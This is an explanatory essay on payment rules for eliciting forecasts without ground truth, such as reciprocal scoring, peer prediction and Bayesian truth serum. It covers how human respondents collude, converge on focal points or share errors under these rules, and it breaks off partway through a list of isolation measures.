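# Designing opinion-elicitation tasks that resist coordination

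## Why payment for agreement can reward a wrong answer

Forecasting tournaments usually pay people for being right, which the organiser judges by scoring their probabilities against what happened. This only works if the outcome is known while the money still matters. Scott Alexander (2021), in *Mantic Monday 11/1/21*, gave two difficulties with paying for forecasts of whether nuclear war will destroy civilisation by 2100. A payout in eighty years motivates nobody now, and nobody could collect winnings after civilisation was destroyed. Questions about what a policy would have done are even harder to score, because the answer is never known.

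Researchers ask such questions anyway. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people to estimate risks including those from nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. Some were experts in those fields, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, later scored both groups on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate, so the scores did not resolve their disagreement about 2100.

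One way round the problem is to pay forecasters for predicting one another. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended this for topics where feedback on accuracy is slow. The 2022 tournament did some of this, and Alexander reports in *The Extinction Tournament* that participants could earn money by correctly guessing what other people would guess. His 2021 post describes a simpler version he had heard about at a meetup. The organizer splits forecasters into many isolated teams, asks each team what all the others will guess, and gives the prize to the team closest to the average. A team that thinks the others are about as clever and well informed as itself has no better guide to their estimates than its own. The hope is that the easiest way for all the teams to match is therefore to work out the right answer.

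A *respondent* is anyone the organiser asks for an opinion or forecast. A respondent's *peer* is another respondent whose answer the organiser uses to score theirs, and a respondent's *signal* is their private evidence about the question. *Peer scoring* is any payment that depends on other respondents' answers instead of on an outcome. Its simplest form, *output agreement*, pays respondents for giving the same answer or a close one.

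### Beauty contests and meeting places

Such payments are a problem because the people predicting one another all know that they are doing so. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes compared professional investors to entrants in a newspaper competition. Each entrant picks the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the one whose choice is closest to the average preference of all the entrants. An entrant who wants to win tries to guess what average opinion expects average opinion to be, which Keynes called the third degree. He doesn't pick the faces he likes best, or even those most people sincerely like best, because most people aren't picking sincerely either. Keynes believed that some people go on to the fourth and fifth degrees. He also thought that an investor who tries to estimate what an asset will really yield over its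 life works harder and runs greater risks than one who tries to guess the crowd.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gave an informal sample of people problems in which each person had to guess what the others would choose. In one, they had to meet a stranger in New York City without agreeing on a place or time and with no way to communicate. An absolute majority chose Grand Central Station, and virtually all chose noon. In another, they won if they all wrote the same positive number, and two-fifths wrote 1. In another, they could keep any sum of money on which they all agreed. Of 41 people, 12 named $1,000,000, and all but three named a power of ten.

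Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, an answer that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. It helps a great deal if the answer is unique. It does not have to be true, and the question may not even have a correct answer, as was the case for the people who named a million dollars.

Focal points also depend on who is answering and when. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview by Steelman (2005), Schelling said that many of his respondents in the 1950s were students at men's colleges in New England, who met their dates in New York and came in by train to Grand Central. Later students almost never named Grand Central. A designer therefore cannot list the focal points once and remove them all.

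This was Alexander's concern about the isolated teams. They could all converge on the right answer, but they could also converge on "one thousand", since it is a very round number and every team knows the others can see that too. For a probability, the equivalent would be 50%, or perhaps 1%. The teams could converge this way without communicating, even in sealed rooms.

### Anna, Bob and Charlie

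Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) examined the same concern in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using three imaginary forecasters. Their method recruits people with strong track records, divides them into separate groups, and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) fairly describes this method as output agreement in groups.

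In the example, Anna, Bob and Charlie must each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, without knowing what the others will answer. Each can write 0, which takes little effort; 100 million, perhaps after a quick web search; or 500 million, which takes serious modelling. They win a large prize if all three write the same number, and nothing otherwise.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no respondent can gain by changing only their own. This game has three simple equilibria, in which everybody writes 0, everybody writes 100 million, or everybody writes 500 million. Suppose that Bob and Charlie write 0. Anna may have an excellent model and be quite sure that the figure is near 500 million, but if she writes that, she forfeits the prize she would get for writing 0. The organiser cannot correct them, because the organiser is paying to find out the figure.

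Forecasters earn the same prize for agreeing on any of the three numbers, but some numbers take more work to reach than others. If they all write 0, they collect the full prize without doing any modelling, so the worst answer leaves them best off. Karger and colleagues rule out this outcome by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the work and that the others know it.

Even when evidence takes no effort or money to obtain, respondents can earn less by answering honestly than by all giving the same answer. Take a yes-or-no question under output agreement, and suppose that whichever way a respondent's evidence points, there is a 70% chance that a peer's evidence points the same way. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, because the honest answer matches 70% of the time and the opposite answer only 30%. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) gives the general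 condition that each signal must make a peer more likely to have the same signal than the opposite one. But if all respondents say "yes" regardless of their evidence, they match every time and are paid more often than if they were all honest. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, one in which answers do not depend on anyone's signal. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) reports the same pattern for peer prediction, a more elaborate family of payment rules in which truth-telling is an equilibrium but typically not the best-paid one.

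Karger and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that their forecasters will report honestly. Each forecaster spends some effort e, at a cost C(e), and receives an unbiased estimate of the true value θ, which gets more precise with effort. She then submits a forecast f, and her satisfaction is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f̄ is the average of everyone's forecasts, π is the size of the prize for being near that average, and α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake. When the others report their own estimates, she does best to report hers.

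If α is zero, "everyone writes 1,000 and nobody does any research" is also an equilibrium. An α above zero removes that equilibrium, but only for people who reason a long way ahead. If α is a hundredth of π, and a forecaster expects everyone else to write 1,000, her best reply is only about 1% of the way from 1,000 to her own estimate. She will go most of the way only if she expects the others to make the same correction, expects them to expect it of her, and so on, for far more rounds than Keynes's third degree.

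In a June 2021 experiment, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, using questions that would resolve within the month. One group could win a bonus for accuracy against the outcome, another for closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. The main measure was a standardised error, where lower is better. The median was −0.53 for the group scored on outcomes, −0.52 for the group scored against the panel and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used the whole spread of each forecast, the group scored against the panel did somewhat worse than the group scored on outcomes (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03).

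That result supports reciprocal scoring, but it doesn't test the Anna, Bob and Charlie problem. The 17 superforecasters on the panel were competing for a prize for predicting the outcome accurately. They had no reason to write a round number, so neither did anyone trying to predict them. The experiment shows that people will do the work when their target is honest, but not what they do when the target is also trying to predict them.

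### Collusion, tacit coordination and shared error

Respondents can give the same wrong answer because they colluded, coordinated tacitly or made the same mistake, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another.

*Collusion* is coordination by communication or prior agreement. In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, written after the reciprocal scoring paper came out, Alexander gives the example of a forecaster who phones a friend on the other team to say that his own side will predict 7, which lets both of them win. Karger and colleagues propose hiding who is on which team, monitoring how forecasters reason, and scoring people against several teams or randomly chosen members of them. Alexander was not sure this would stop a dedicated cheater, though he thought most tournaments get by anyway.

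*Tacit coordination* is convergence on a focal point without communication. Hiding the teams from one another does not prevent it, because Schelling's respondents coordinated without being able to talk to each other. The focal point can be subtler than a round number. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider students who grade one another's essays. Reading an essay properly takes time, while its length, formatting and grammatical mistakes are visible at a glance. Students who all grade by length will agree closely, but their grades will still vary from essay to essay, as real grades do, so an organiser who looks only for suspiciously uniform answers will miss the problem.

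Gao and colleagues proved that when respondents have such cues, a payment rule based only on their reports cannot guarantee that honest work pays best if the organiser does not know how the signals are distributed. It is less clear how often people exploit this. Gao and colleagues counted three experiments in which respondents reported truthfully under peer scoring and one in which they settled on uninformative answers.

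*Shared error* is honest agreement on a wrong answer, which happens when respondents use the same evidence or have the same bias. In a further study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies would change American deaths from COVID-19, and the teams' estimates were close. Alexander checked them against what he considered the best paper on the subject, by Brauner and colleagues, and found that the policies were ranked in roughly the same order. He did not find the match very impressive, because the forecasters could have found the same paper and repeated its results. If they had, the two teams and the paper would amount to one piece of evidence, and both teams would repeat any mistake in the paper.

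Peer scoring can make shared error worse because it pays the one person who knows better to keep quiet. Alexander imagines a forecaster who overhears Vladimir Putin announcing a nuclear war for tomorrow. She could make a fortune on this in a prediction market, but in a beauty contest, where she is paid to match other forecasters who haven't heard the news, she should leave it out of her forecast. Similarly, a good forecaster who correctly predicts that weaker peers will give a poor answer is paid to give the same answer.

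Karger and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which a relevant article is written in a language that few people read. They propose large teams whose members talk freely among themselves. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. This calculation fails if the chances are not independent. For example, if the article is in Hungarian and nobody on the other team reads Hungarian, the team will miss it whatever its size.

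### What a coordinated answer is worth

It helps to put the respondent's temptation into figures. The comparison below is this text's own bookkeeping, with invented numbers, and no theorem stands behind it. An answer is worth

prize × chance of matching − cost of producing the answer

where the chance of matching is the one that a respondent faces if the peers go about the task in the same way. The *cheapest coordinated answer* is the one with the highest worth, which need not be the one that takes the least work.

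Suppose the prize for matching answers is 100. Finding the truth takes time and effort worth 20, and two people who both do the work reach the same answer 70% of the time, so seeking the truth is worth 70 − 20 = 50 on average. Choosing a round number takes no effort. People who choose one do not always pick the same one (some write 100, others 1,000), but suppose they match 60% of the time. A round number is then worth 60, more than the truth, even though it matches less often. If the design of the task cuts the round-number match rate to 30%, a round number is worth 30 and the truth is the better choice. The two are worth the same when round numbers match 50% of the time.

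The organiser could get the same reversal by reducing the cost of honest work below 10, getting honest answers to match more than 80% of the time, or raising the prize above 200. Raising the prize works only because the truth matches more often than the round number in this example. If the round number matched 75% of the time, no prize would be large enough.

Under the improved design, coordinating on round numbers is still an equilibrium. A respondent who is convinced that everyone else is still looking for round numbers expects 30 from joining them, but loses 20 if she does the honest work and her answer matches nobody's. This equilibrium now pays less than the honest one, so respondents have less reason to expect it of one another.

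Measures against coordination reduce its advantage over honest answering in different ways. Isolation makes a prearranged answer less likely to match and harder to arrange. Two friends who are sure to score each other will match nearly every time, but if the organiser scores each of them against one person drawn at random from fifty on the other team, each is scored against the other only one time in fifty. A tight deadline leaves less opportunity to pass an answer along, though it also makes honest work harder. Wording can make a focal point less likely to match. If half the respondents must give a number of deaths and the other half a share of the population, they can no longer all match by answering "one thousand". Scoring answers against the honest estimate of an expert outside the game makes honest answers more likely to match and coordinated ones less likely.

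Shared error does not appear in the comparison as a temptation, because the people who report it believe they are telling the truth. A prejudice that 90% of respondents hold takes no effort to report and matches nine times in ten, so reporting it is worth 90. Evidence from outside the respondents' shared pool of information helps, and getting it depends largely on which experts the organiser picks.

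Under plain output agreement, respondents earn the same 100 for any match, however easy it was. An organiser can change the payment rule to pay less for agreement that respondents would reach on any question, and more for agreement that is specific to the question asked.

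## Choosing the payment rule

On some questions, plain output agreement pays a respondent less for an honest answer than for a dishonest one, even when everyone else answers honestly.

Suppose an organiser wants to know whether a chemical is harmful, and asks several people to run one quick test each. Everybody knows that about 20% of such chemicals are harmful and that the test gives the right result 70% of the time. A respondent's signal is the result of her own test, "yes" or "no", and the organiser wants her to report it.

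Of every 100 such chemicals, 20 are harmful and 14 of those test "yes". The other 80 are harmless, but 24 of them also test "yes". A respondent whose test is "yes" therefore puts the chance of harm at 14 in 38, or 36.8%. The chance that a peer's test is also "yes" is 0.368 × 0.7 + 0.632 × 0.3, which is 44.7%. If the peer is honest, "no" is more likely to match than "yes", so the respondent answers "no". A respondent whose test is "no" puts the chance that a peer has the same result at 66.1%, and also answers "no". Everyone collects the prize by answering "no" whatever their test result, so the organiser learns nothing from the tests.

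Honest reporting was at least an equilibrium in the earlier example, where a peer had a 70% chance of sharing a respondent's signal, whichever signal it was. Here it is not an equilibrium because of the low base rate, and many of the catastrophes that forecasters study have base rates far below 20%.

In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) worked out what output agreement does collect. In their example, two strangers see the same photograph and score if they type the same label. A player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is. Waggoner and Chen proved that, for any question, output agreement has an equilibrium in which both players give the answer that follows from their *common knowledge*, which is what both know, both know that both know, and so on without end. A player who alone departs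 from that equilibrium loses money. In the chemical example, the 20% and the 70% are common knowledge and the test results are not, so the equilibrium answer is "no".

Players also have to find the equilibrium. Waggoner and Chen imagine a player, Amanda, who starts with her honest answer, then works out her best reply to Ben's honest answer, then her best reply to his best reply, and so on. If the question asks for a mean, such as a restaurant's average rating, this reasoning leads to the common-knowledge answer. If it asks for a median or the most likely outcome, the reasoning may lead to the wrong answer even when both players are almost certain of the right one. An organiser who has to use output agreement is therefore safer asking for a mean.

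Waggoner and Chen also showed that no payment rule can extract anything finer than common knowledge unless the organiser assumes something about how respondents' information is related. The rules below differ mainly in the assumptions they require.

### Scoring an answer as a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction method in 2005. As Kong and colleagues describe it, the organiser first calculates how likely a peer is to have a "yes" signal, given the respondent's own signal. In the example, the chance is 44.7% if the respondent has a "yes" and 33.9% if she has a "no". She reports only "yes" or "no", and the organiser converts her answer into the corresponding forecast of what a randomly chosen peer will report. The organiser then scores that forecast with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which forecasters expect to earn most by giving the probability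 they actually believe.

The Brier rule is one such formula. A forecast of q earns 2q − q² − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 2(1 − q) − q² − (1 − q)² if it does not. For the chemical, this gives the following payments.

| Respondent's report | Peer reports "yes" | Peer reports "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" (a forecast of 44.7%) | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| "No" (a forecast of 33.9%) | 0.13 | 0.77 |

If her peers are honest, a respondent with a "yes" test now expects 0.506 from answering "yes" and 0.482 from answering "no". She still thinks the peer will probably report "no", but answering "no" would commit her to a forecast of 33.9%, which she knows is too low. Honesty is an equilibrium again, but only by 0.024.

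Honest respondents average 0.53, but each would earn 0.77 in the equilibrium where everyone always answers "no". *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with one task, two respondents and yes-or-no signals, any rule that asks only for the signal and makes honesty an equilibrium also has a better-paid uninformative equilibrium.

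For larger groups, Kong and colleagues modified the method and chose the scoring rule so that honest reporting earns more than any other equilibrium. They call this making truth *focal*. This differs from Schelling's focal point, because an equilibrium can pay the most without any respondent noticing it.

To make truth focal in this way, the organiser must know the respondents' *prior*, meaning how likely they think each combination of signals is before they see their own. The proof covers interchangeable respondents with positively related yes-or-no signals. It also requires "yes" and "no" signals to differ in frequency, as they do in the example (38% and 62%). If the frequencies were equal, the payments would be symmetric, and respondents who all swapped "yes" and "no" would earn as much as honest ones. In the example, when all the others swap, a respondent expects a peer to report "yes"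 at least 55% of the time whatever her own test says, so with the payments above she expects to earn more by always answering "yes" than by swapping too.

The organiser's estimate of the prior can be somewhat wrong, because the table still rewards honesty if respondents believe the base rate is anywhere between about 12% and 41%. But if they believe it is 50%, a respondent with a "no" test expects a peer to report "yes" 42% of the time. That makes "yes" the better answer for her too, so the reports again reveal nothing about the tests. For a question like the chance of human extinction by 2100, the respondents' prior is a large part of what the organiser is paying to find out.

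### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

If respondents answer several similar questions, the organiser can measure how often their answers would agree regardless of the question. Shnayder and colleagues describe a rule for yes-or-no answers that Dasgupta and Ghosh based on this idea in 2013. The organiser marks some tasks as bonus tasks without telling respondents which ones. A respondent earns 1 if she and a peer agree on a bonus task, and loses 1 if her answer on a second task agrees with the peer's answer on a third.

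Two honest respondents who test the same chemical both get "yes" 17% of the time and both get "no" 41% of the time, so they agree 58% of the time. Two who test different chemicals agree 0.38² + 0.62² = 52.9% of the time. Honest respondents therefore earn 0.58 − 0.529 = 0.051 on average. If everyone always answers "no", they agree every time on both the bonus task and the different tasks, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

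The rule also removes the incentive to give the likelier answer. If a respondent's test result is "yes" and she answers "yes", she matches her peer 44.7% of the time on a shared chemical and 38% of the time across different chemicals, so she gains on average. If she answers "no", she matches 55.3% of the time on the shared chemical and 62% of the time across different chemicals, so she loses on average.

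The reward for honesty is small, though. If p is the base rate and a the accuracy of the test, it averages 2p(1 − p)(2a − 1)². The reward would be 0.205 with a 90% accurate test, but only 0.003 with a 70% accurate test and a base rate of 1%. In the main example, if honest work costs the respondent 20, as in the earlier comparison, the organiser has to offer about 390 per agreement to cover that cost. The score on one bonus task also varies by about 0.7 either way, far more than the reward, so an honest respondent would need some 750 independently scored tasks for their average to be two standard errors above zero.

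The rule assumes that tasks look alike beforehand and that respondents treat them all the same way, but both assumptions can fail. Suppose respondents ignore their tests and answer "yes" whenever a chemical's name has more than ten letters, which is true of half the names. They agree on every shared chemical and on half of the different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, about ten times what they would earn by answering truthfully. The students who graded essays by length used the same strategy. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown had already suggested addressing it by checking some answers against the truth.

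With more than two possible answers, paying only for exact matches can also reward untruthful reports. A grader who thinks an essay deserves 4 out of 5 may think a peer is more likely than usual to give it a 5. Shnayder and colleagues proved that a direct extension of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule makes truthful reporting the best-paid behaviour if having one signal always makes a peer less likely than usual to have any different signal. They found that grades on a large online course platform did not meet this condition.

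Their *correlated agreement* mechanism handles such cases by widening what counts as agreement. For every pair of answers, the organiser takes how often the pair occurs on the same task and subtracts how often it would occur by chance. If the difference is positive, the pair counts as a match in both the bonus and the penalty. In the chemical example, "yes" with "yes" gives 0.17 − 0.38² = +0.026, "no" with "no" also gives +0.026, and each mixed pair gives −0.026, so only identical answers count as matches and the mechanism reduces to Dasgupta and Ghosh's. For the essays, a 4 and a 5 might count as a match.

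The organiser needs to know only which pairs of answers come out positive, and can estimate this from the reports if there are many tasks. Once the organiser knows the positive pairs, two respondents and three tasks are enough. No behaviour then earns more than honesty, and answering without looking at the task earns strictly less. Some other informed behaviours may earn as much as honesty. For example, if "joyful" and "happy" match with exactly the same answers, a respondent who writes "happy" for both loses nothing.

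An organiser who does not even know which answers go together needs more tasks. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) looked for rules that never reward a respondent for distorting her reports, however the signals are related, and that pay zero on average for unrelated answers. If the number of shared tasks is fixed at three or fewer, any such rule has an expected payment of zero, even for related answers. With four or five tasks and yes-or-no answers, the only rule that avoids this, up to scale, is Yuqing Kong's Determinant Mutual Information. Other rules become possible with six or more tasks. If the number of tasks scored is chosen at random, the average number needed can be below three.

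Kong's rule splits four tasks into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if the respondents agree on both chemicals and give "yes" on one and "no" on the other. It scores −1 if they disagree on both, in opposite directions, and 0 in every other case. The payment is the product of the two scores. In the chemical example each pair averages 0.051, so respondents who answer truthfully earn an average of 0.051², or 0.0026. This is about a twentieth of what they would earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which assumes more about the signals. Kong's rule also needs more tasks when questions have more possible answers. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, each respondent would have to answer 20 questions if every question had ten possible answers.

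None of this helps much with a single question about the year 2100. An organiser could put questions on nuclear war, pandemics and AI into one batch, but nobody would think them interchangeable beforehand.

### Asking for a prediction as well as an answer

*Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec introduced in 2004, works with one question and does not need to know the prior. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, give the score for an answer as

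log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it turns out more common than people predicted. A second part of the score rewards the prediction itself for accuracy.

Suppose a large, honest crowd tests the chemical. Respondents with a "yes" test predict that 44.7% will answer "yes", and those with a "no" test predict 33.9%. If the chemical is harmful, 70% answer "yes" against an average prediction of about 41%, and "yes" scores 0.53. If it is harmless, 30% answer "yes" against an average prediction of about 37%, and "yes" scores −0.20. A respondent with a "yes" test believes there is a 36.8% chance of harm, so she expects to score 0.07 by answering "yes" and −0.17 by answering "no". Her expected score is therefore higher if she answers honestly, even though she thinks most people will disagree with her.

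Truth serum is also the only rule in this section that can pay an informed minority to contradict a popular mistake. Suppose 60% of respondents wrongly answer "yes" and expect 90% to agree with them. The other 40% know that the answer is "no" but expect only 25% to say so. The average prediction for "no" is about 14%, but 40% actually give that answer, so "no" scores 1.02 and "yes" scores −0.33. If every respondent made the same mistake, nobody would give the correct answer and earn the higher score.

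The method needs a large crowd because it compares predictions with the crowd's actual answers. It also gives respondents little collective reason to be honest. In the version Frank and colleagues used, all the scores add up to zero, so honest respondents earn 0 on average. If everybody answers "no" and predicts that everybody will answer "no", each respondent also earns 0. Coordinating doesn't raise their pay, but it spares them the effort of taking the test.

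### Why a universal swap can earn as much as the truth

Suppose every respondent reports "yes" when her test comes out "no", and "no" when it comes out "yes". This is a *relabelled equilibrium* under the multi-task rule. Two respondents' reports still match exactly when their test results match, which happens 58% of the time for the same chemical and 52.9% of the time for different chemicals. They earn the difference, 0.051, the same as if they were honest.

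Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that no payment rule can avoid this in general if the organiser does not know the prior. Comparing two worlds illustrates their argument. In World A, 38% of tests come out "yes". World B is the same except that the manufacturer has swapped the printed labels, so 62% come out "yes".

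If everyone is honest in World A and everyone swaps in World B, the organiser receives the same answers with the same probabilities in both worlds, and so pays the same amounts. Each respondent also has the same beliefs about what her peers will report. So if honesty is an equilibrium in World A, swapping is an equilibrium in World B. By the same reasoning, swapping in World A looks the same to the organiser as honesty in World B.

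Suppose some rule paid honesty strictly more than swapping in both worlds. Swapping in World A earns what honesty earns in World B, so honesty would earn more in World A than in World B. Likewise, swapping in World B earns what honesty earns in World A, so honesty would earn more in World B than in World A. Both cannot be true, so no such rule exists.

The result covers any rule that pays based on reports alone, including rules that ask for predictions, as truth serum does. For every such rule and every relabelling, there is some prior respondents could hold under which the relabelling earns at least as much as honesty, though a swap doesn't necessarily tie with the truth on every question. An organiser who knows the prior can avoid this problem, as the peer-prediction table for the chemical showed, and so can one who has an answer from outside the group.

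Kong and Schoenebeck also built a rule that comes as close as the proof allows. Their Disagreement Mechanism pays individuals for agreeing and the group for disagreeing, so respondents who coordinate to agree more reduce the total payment. Honest respondents earn as much as they would under any relabelling, and strictly more than in any other equilibrium in which all respondents use the same strategy.

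Some researchers regard relabelled equilibria, in which respondents all swap the meanings of the answers, as unnatural and risky because they need extreme coordination. That seems right for "yes" and "no", whose meanings everybody knows. A respondent who swaps alone loses money, and no obvious cue would lead everybody to swap at once, so uninformative answers are the more practical worry.

### When respondents know more than they can report

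The chemical tests, like the answers, come out "yes" or "no", but evidence is usually finer than that. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) considers graders who can form any impression of an essay's quality but can report only "high" or "low". In its example, an average essay is at 0, and the organiser tells the graders to answer "high" above 0.1. Under output agreement, a grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks there is only a 48% chance that a peer's is above 0.1, so she answers "low". Other graders just above the line do the same, which in effect raises the line to 0.13, and then perhaps to 0.16. Each rise gives the next graders the same reason to switch, until everybody answers "low" to everything. The line would stay in place only if it were at exactly 0, and even then the smallest error would start it moving.

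Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule does better because, under some conditions, graders return to a particular line between "low" and "high" after a disturbance, while "low for everything" is unstable. But often there is only one such line, and it depends on how the graders' impressions are distributed, so the organiser cannot choose what "high" means. Determinant Mutual Information and a small-group version of truth serum have the same weakness. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes asking for "low", "medium" or "high" under correlated agreement and converting the answers to two grades afterwards, which gives the organiser more lines to choose from.

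Asking for a ranking avoids the problem in some cases. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay respondents according to how many pairs of items they put in the same order as a peer. This is still output agreement, but a comparison between two similar items has no lopsided base rate. In the chemical example, a respondent whose tests came back "yes" for one chemical and "no" for another would match a peer about 55% of the time by ranking the first as more dangerous, if peers are honest and toss a coin when their own two results are the same. Answering "yes" for the first chemical matched a peer only 44.7% of the time.

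Chen and colleagues proved that when everyone else ranks honestly, honest ranking improves the whole distribution of a respondent's payments, not just the average, so it also suits respondents who dislike risk. The result requires that the items look interchangeable before anyone examines them, and that any two items are more likely to be ranked in their true order than in the reverse. Respondents must also be unable to coordinate on an outside ordering, since they would agree perfectly if they all ranked the items in the order listed, for example. They tested the payments on simulated rankings and an existing dataset of sushi preferences, so the tests cannot show whether paid respondents would coordinate on the listed order.

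### What people do when paid this way

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues had 1,988 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, play 861 games. In the game's story, a house gives each child either an M&M or a gummy bear, and a clown pays the children according to what they and the others claim to have received. A child with one kind of sweet had reason to think the others were more likely to have it too. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds.

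Four versions used peer prediction, with about 100 games per version. Each game had three or four players and lasted 20 or 30 rounds. Players received a bonus, in dollars, equal to their average payment per round.

| Version | Honesty pays | Identical claims pay | How games ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: M&M pays best | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | About 46% on "M&M" for everyone, at most 5% honest |
| 2: both sweets pay the same | 0.98 | 1.50 | 36% on "gummy bear" for everyone, under 4% honest |
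| 3: identical claims are not an equilibrium | 0.90 | 0.80 | Under 5% on a three-to-one split, none honest |
| 4: identical claims pay badly | 0.50 | 0.15 | Under 2% on "M&M" for everyone, none honest |

In a fifth version, each worker played alone for a flat 0.90 a round, and most were consistently honest. On this evidence, peer prediction made people less honest than having no incentive did.

In the second version, "M&M" and "gummy bear" paid the same, and players settled on "gummy bear" because gummy bears were slightly more common (55%). That small difference was enough to create a focal point, and players later told the researchers that they had chosen it deliberately. The researchers inferred no swapping strategies in any of the four peer-prediction versions, which supports Kong and Schoenebeck's view of relabelling.

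The result of the fourth version is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that people will choose honesty if it pays better. Honesty paid more than three times as much as identical claims, yet players did not settle on it in any game. But the rule also paid well for some other combinations of claims. If three players claimed "M&M" and one claimed "gummy bear", the three received 1.50 each and the fourth 0.10. This was not an equilibrium, but players averaged 0.57, more than the 0.50 they would have earned by all being honest. Shnayder and colleagues cite a simulation in which honesty is much more stable when it is the best-paid behaviour. However, the simulated players learn from their earnings, and the real ones may have found a table of eight payments confusing.

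The experiment also made coordination unusually easy. Kong and colleagues point out that players saw the payment table but were not told that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real organiser would want to mention. Reporting a sweet takes no effort, so flat pay's failure to reward effort did no harm. A one-off forecast hidden until the end would give respondents far less chance to learn from each other.

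Frank and colleagues tested truth serum on a larger scale, also on Mechanical Turk. In one experiment, they asked people to flip a coin five times and paid them a cent for each head they reported. Honest reports would be about 50% tails, but the 2,032 people in the control group reported only 43%, so some evidently lied. The researchers told another 1,822 people that an algorithm would assess their honesty and that the top third would receive 50 cents. This group reported 47% tails.

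The formula itself probably did not make people more honest. In a similar experiment with dice, about 1,000 people saw a running truth-serum score beside each option, and about 1,000 were told only that the algorithm existed. Both groups were more honest than the controls, and the two groups' reported rolls did not differ significantly. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* calls this kind of announcement the "intimidation method". It would have the same effect if the organiser never calculated a score. It also tells people that honesty will maximise their pay, which is true only if the others are honest and the theory's assumptions hold, so relying on it erodes participants' trust.

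The same review describes better tests of the payments. Weaver and Prelec showed respondents their truth-serum scores as they went along, without telling them that honesty paid. The respondents claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey progressed. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee tried *peer betting*, in which people bet on what others will answer, and explained the payments in full. Respondents guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do unpaid chores to draw marbles from the right box as evidence. Those paid by peer betting did more chores than those on flat pay, but fewer than those paid for being right.

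There is less evidence on forecasts. *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) compared peer prediction with prediction markets on a public polling platform and reported similar performance. The review also cites a study of rare-event forecasts by Atanasov and colleagues, in which scoring people against a combination of other people's forecasts made them more accurate than flat pay did, and about as accurate as scoring them against the outcome. This suggests that forecasters often make an effort when a rule gives them a reason to, but not whether they would keep doing so if they had 20 rounds to find an easier strategy.

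The table sets out what each rule requires and how far it deals with collusion, tacit coordination and shared error.

| Rule | What it needs | Collusion | Tacit coordination | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | One question; each signal must make the same signal likelier than any other in a peer | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Original peer prediction | One question; a known prior | Little protection, since an agreed constant answer can earn more than truth | Removes the pull towards the likelier answer, but constant answers can still pay more | No protection |
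| Peer prediction with truth made focal | As above, with yes-or-no signals of unequal frequency | A constant answer or a swap earns less than truth | Constant answers earn less than truth; cheap cues remain | No protection |
| Dasgupta and Ghosh's multi-task rule | Three or more similar yes-or-no tasks; positively related signals | A constant answer earns nothing, but a swap ties with truth | Constant answers earn nothing; cheap cues can earn more than truth | No protection |
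| Correlated agreement | Three or more similar tasks; knowledge of which answers go together | As for the multi-task rule | As for the multi-task rule | No protection |
| Determinant Mutual Information | Four or more similar tasks for yes-or-no answers, more for longer lists; no knowledge of how signals are related | As for the multi-task rule | As for the multi-task rule, with a much smaller reward for truth | No protection |
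| Bayesian truth serum | One question with a list of answers; a large crowd with a common prior; a prediction from each respondent | No gain in total pay from a constant answer, but no loss either | As for collusion | Some protection, if an informed minority knows that it is a minority |
| Ranking agreement | Several items that look interchangeable beforehand | No protection against an agreed order | Removes the pull of a lopsided base rate; the listed order remains a focal point | No protection |

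## Keeping respondents apart

Two friends who agree on an answer beforehand can still do well under many of these payment rules if the organiser scores them against each other. Whatever the rule, the organiser can control who scores whom and what respondents know about one another. The full isolation procedure below builds on the precautions that Karger and colleagues recommend.

1. Divide respondents into separate teams at random, and score each person only against people on other teams. Known friends and colleagues go on the same team, where neither can be the other's peer.
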